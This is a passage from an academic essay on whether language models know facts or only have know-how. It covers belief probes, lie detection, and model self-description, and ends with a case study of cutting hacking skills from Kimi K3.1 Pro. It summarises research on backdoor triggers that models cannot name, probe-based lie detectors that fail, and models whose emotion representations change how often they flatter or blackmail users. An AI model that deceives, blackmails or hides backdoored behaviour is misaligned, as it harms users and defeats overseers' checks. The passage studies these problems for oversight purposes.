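The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. The groups were small, so the 34% of computer scientists who answered "yes" to the first question were about 13 people. The answers also date from 2024. But only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists ruled out knowledge in everything that is not human.

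The two groups also disagreed about what knowledge is. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed that it is true belief, whereas 49% of the philosophers disagreed. The philosophers' preferred definition was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which 62% of them and 57% of the computer scientists accepted. Fierro and colleagues take this definition to mean that a model knows something only if it arrives at a true belief by aiming at the truth. It is difficult to test whether a model aims at the truth, and critics of next-word prediction deny that it does.

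Whether a model knows a particular fact can depend on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama 3, about the platypus. It answered correctly that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. It did not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires a belief to be consistent with all the model's other beliefs. It did know this under the definition that requires justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also passed a looser test, which requires a belief to lead mostly to correct predictions.

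The strict definition is too demanding. Many people would say that mammals do not lay eggs, forgetting the exceptions, yet they still know that a platypus is a mammal. A sensible standard has to tolerate some inconsistency in both people and models, but it should distinguish a forgotten exception from GPT-4's failure with the sphere and the cube, where the answer changed with the wording.

| Position | Does a language model know facts? | Does it know how to do things? | What does the system with the checked proof know? |
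|---|---|---|---|
| Yildirim and Paul | Yes, instrumentally; worldly knowledge is at best partial | It has abilities, which are the basis of its instrumental knowledge | That the theorem is true, if it can reliably say so when asked |
| Goddu and colleagues | No | No, because it does not really do anything | Nothing; its users may know the theorem |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, in the full sense | Yes, if planning and acting involve know-how | Both how to prove the theorem and that it is true |
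| Löwenstein | Left open | Only if understanding guides its ability | How to prove the theorem, if it understands what makes a proof work |
| *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* | Not dependably, because likely text can be false | It has procedural memory, which may fall short of know-how | Perhaps how to prove the theorem, without knowing that it is true |

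## What depends on the kind of knowledge attributed

Whether a language model knows a platform number or is merely able to produce it matters little to a traveller who gets the right one. It matters more to people who want to read a model's beliefs, catch it lying, rely on its reports about itself, or make it less dangerous.

### Listing a system's beliefs

Researchers who look inside a network often search for concepts. Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to a proposition matters too. A bank would want to know whether its model believes that lenders often refuse people from a certain group, or has the goal that they be refused. Chalmers therefore proposes "propositional interpretability", explaining what a system does in terms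 of its attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and degrees of confidence.

The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes that another program works out from the system's inner states and, where necessary, its surroundings. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, then the judgment, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on without end.

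Such a log would be empty unless the system had attitudes to propositions. Chalmers answers doubts about whether it does by widening the category. His "generalized propositional attitudes" do not require a mind, so a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. They also do not require anything like a sentence, so a mouse's inner map of its surroundings counts. He is less sure about attitudes directed at something other than a proposition. Worship might be an attitude to an object and intention an attitude to an action, but he concedes that including these is perhaps a stretch.

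If Toribio is right that know-how has content like a map's, it could therefore appear in the log. If know-how is directed at an activity but has no content, the swimmer's log might record her goal of reaching the far wall but nothing about her stroke. Likewise, an accurate log of the chess program that brings its queen out early would omit that habit.

Chalmers discusses a similar case in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers used a second network to separate the model's activity into millions of features. One was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model flattered its user. But a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so Chalmers suggests this feature may correspond to a disposition. Engineers might still be able to use it to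 reduce flattery, but they would be wrong to record it as a belief or a goal.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives a state its content, so there is no general method for deriving a list of attitudes from a network's activity. In practice, researchers mostly train a probe for one proposition at a time, using examples whose truth they already know. This works for an Othello board, but it will not reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues went a little further by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes could produce "Greg lives in Italy". Goals are harder to probe for, because researchers can label sentences as true or false but have no comparable way to label a system's goals.

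### Telling a lie from a mistake

Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken if they believe it, but lying if they believe the capital is Canberra and want to deceive the listener. The statement is false either way, so detecting a lie requires finding out what the speaker believes, as well as checking the facts. If a language model has only an ability to produce answers, it has no beliefs, and its wrong answers are neither lies nor mistaken beliefs.

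Testimony depends on the same distinction. When we take a person's word for something, we trust them to be both well informed and honest, whereas a timetable only has to be accurate. The remedy for bad answers also depends on this distinction, because better information helps a misinformed speaker but can make a deceiver more effective.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

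- **Accuracy.** What researchers read off the state should mostly be true, on questions where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence.** The results should fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** One method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
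- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in producing its answers.

They illustrate the last standard with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose researchers alter the model's activity so that it registers "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the original state as a belief. Coherence and uniformity are further requirements, beyond the three conditions for representation. A state that registers only whether a noun is plural can meet those three conditions.

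A probe can do well on one standard without having found a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately distinguished true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested the method on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had evidently found something that accompanies truth in simple positive sentences but not in negated ones. Coherence alone is not enough either, since the statements in a well-constructed novel also fit together.

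*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four standards and reported better results than earlier work. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activity in the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied material also worked across subjects, which suggests that narrow training data caused some of the earlier failures. Coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little exact agreement with the rules of probability, and proposes measuring the stability of a model's beliefs by degrees. A lie detector would still be hard to trust if it gave different verdicts on two wordings of the same claim.

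Another approach is to infer beliefs from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects imperfectly. The study looked at screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concluded that the concept of belief helps to predict what highly capable models do. The probabilities these models stated in words measured the hidden quantity fairly well. But a lying model could misstate its probabilities too, which is the main reason to examine a model's internals.

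Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A barrister can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and her arguments may all be consistent with this. A state of acceptance might therefore meet all four standards. Friedman and Duede would look at behaviour in many contexts, because acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. The distinction matters for lie detection because, if a model plays a character who thinks the earth is flat, a detector that mistakes acceptance for belief will classify the character's claims as sincere.

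The standards do not fit states that are neither true nor false. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to a model's representations of emotions. Altering these representations changes how often models flatter or blackmail people, which is good evidence that the models use them, but the representations have no direct counterpart to accuracy. The same would be true of know-how without content. Researchers could find the inner state behind a skill and change it, but they could not detect a lie by comparing that state with what the model asserts.

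### Models that describe their own habits

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds, but other models have correctly described habits that nobody had described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models further training on examples of a behaviour. One set of examples showed someone choosing the riskier option in economic decisions, such as a one-in-ten chance of £500 over a certain £40. Another contained computer code with security flaws. The examples never described the behaviour, and the training included no practice in self-description. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, they could name what they had learned to do. One that had learned to write flawed code answered that its code was insecure.

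Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave unusually only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes identify that they had this behavior even when the trigger was absent, but they could not normally output the trigger itself.

When a model that habitually chooses gambles also says "I take risks", its ability has not become factual knowledge. The model still chooses gambles, and that habit is neither true nor false. Because the sentence is true of the model, and the model does not produce it by accident, the model may have acquired a fact, but only in addition to what it could already do. The same applies to the dancer who hears backstage that he has performed a poem.

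The model may not have acquired even that. Training could have strengthened a single feature connected with risk, making the model both choose gambles and use words such as "bold" more often. Its self-description would then be caused by the same feature as its risky choices, and would not be a report of them. Strengthening one feature had a similar effect on Claude 3 Sonnet, which began to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

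*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that models can do more than this. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in imagined situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, so it seems to have had information about itself that the others lacked. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. However, these models were trained to predict themselves, unlike those of Betley and colleagues, so the result does not show how the latter came to describe themselves without such training.

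A better test would be whether a model can use its description of itself for other purposes. Suppose a user wants someone to manage her savings cautiously, and the model that chooses gambles recommends a different adviser because its own choices are too risky. That would be much better evidence that it believes it takes risks than its use of the word "bold". Even then, it would know what it tends to do but not how it does it. This may explain why these models succeed where Claude 3.5 Haiku fails. A model can describe its code as insecure without access to the process that produces the code, but to explain how it added two numbers, it has to describe the process that produced the answer.

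### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a dangerous ability consisted in knowing certain facts, developers could remove it by keeping those facts out of training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it planned to publish so that anyone could run and modify it. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training texts and practice tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills.

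Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

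The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved almost 90% as many tasks as the uncut version and kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3.

This is probably partly because exploiting a flaw takes much more than knowing facts about attacks. An attacker has to read a program, work out what it will do with input its author did not expect, write code that supplies this input, and try again when the first attempt fails. Ordinary programmers do nearly all of this when they look for bugs. If hacking resembles the simple mathematics that Ruis and colleagues studied, a model can learn much of the method from ordinary code and work out some of the missing facts itself. A quiz about known attacks would also be a poor test of whether a model can carry one out, because it would mainly test knowledge of facts.

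Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as texts, so the loss of 9.5 percentage points could be due to either, and the figures are not enough to determine how much of the ability consists of factual knowledge. The model may also have kept many of the facts Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks, because the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). To separate facts from practice, Moonshot would have to train one model without the texts and another without the practice tasks, both from scratch. The overall score also doesn't indicate which tasks the model can no longer do. If these were the hardest ones, the cuts had a larger effect than the small difference suggests.

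Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing a model that would extend what the most capable systems can do in cyberattacks, not to remove the ability. On Moonshot's own test, the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version does not beat it. The cuts therefore reduced what the release added to the abilities of existing open models, though they left most of the ability in place. But anyone who downloads the weights could try to restore what Moonshot left out by training the model further on the same kinds of texts and practice tasks.
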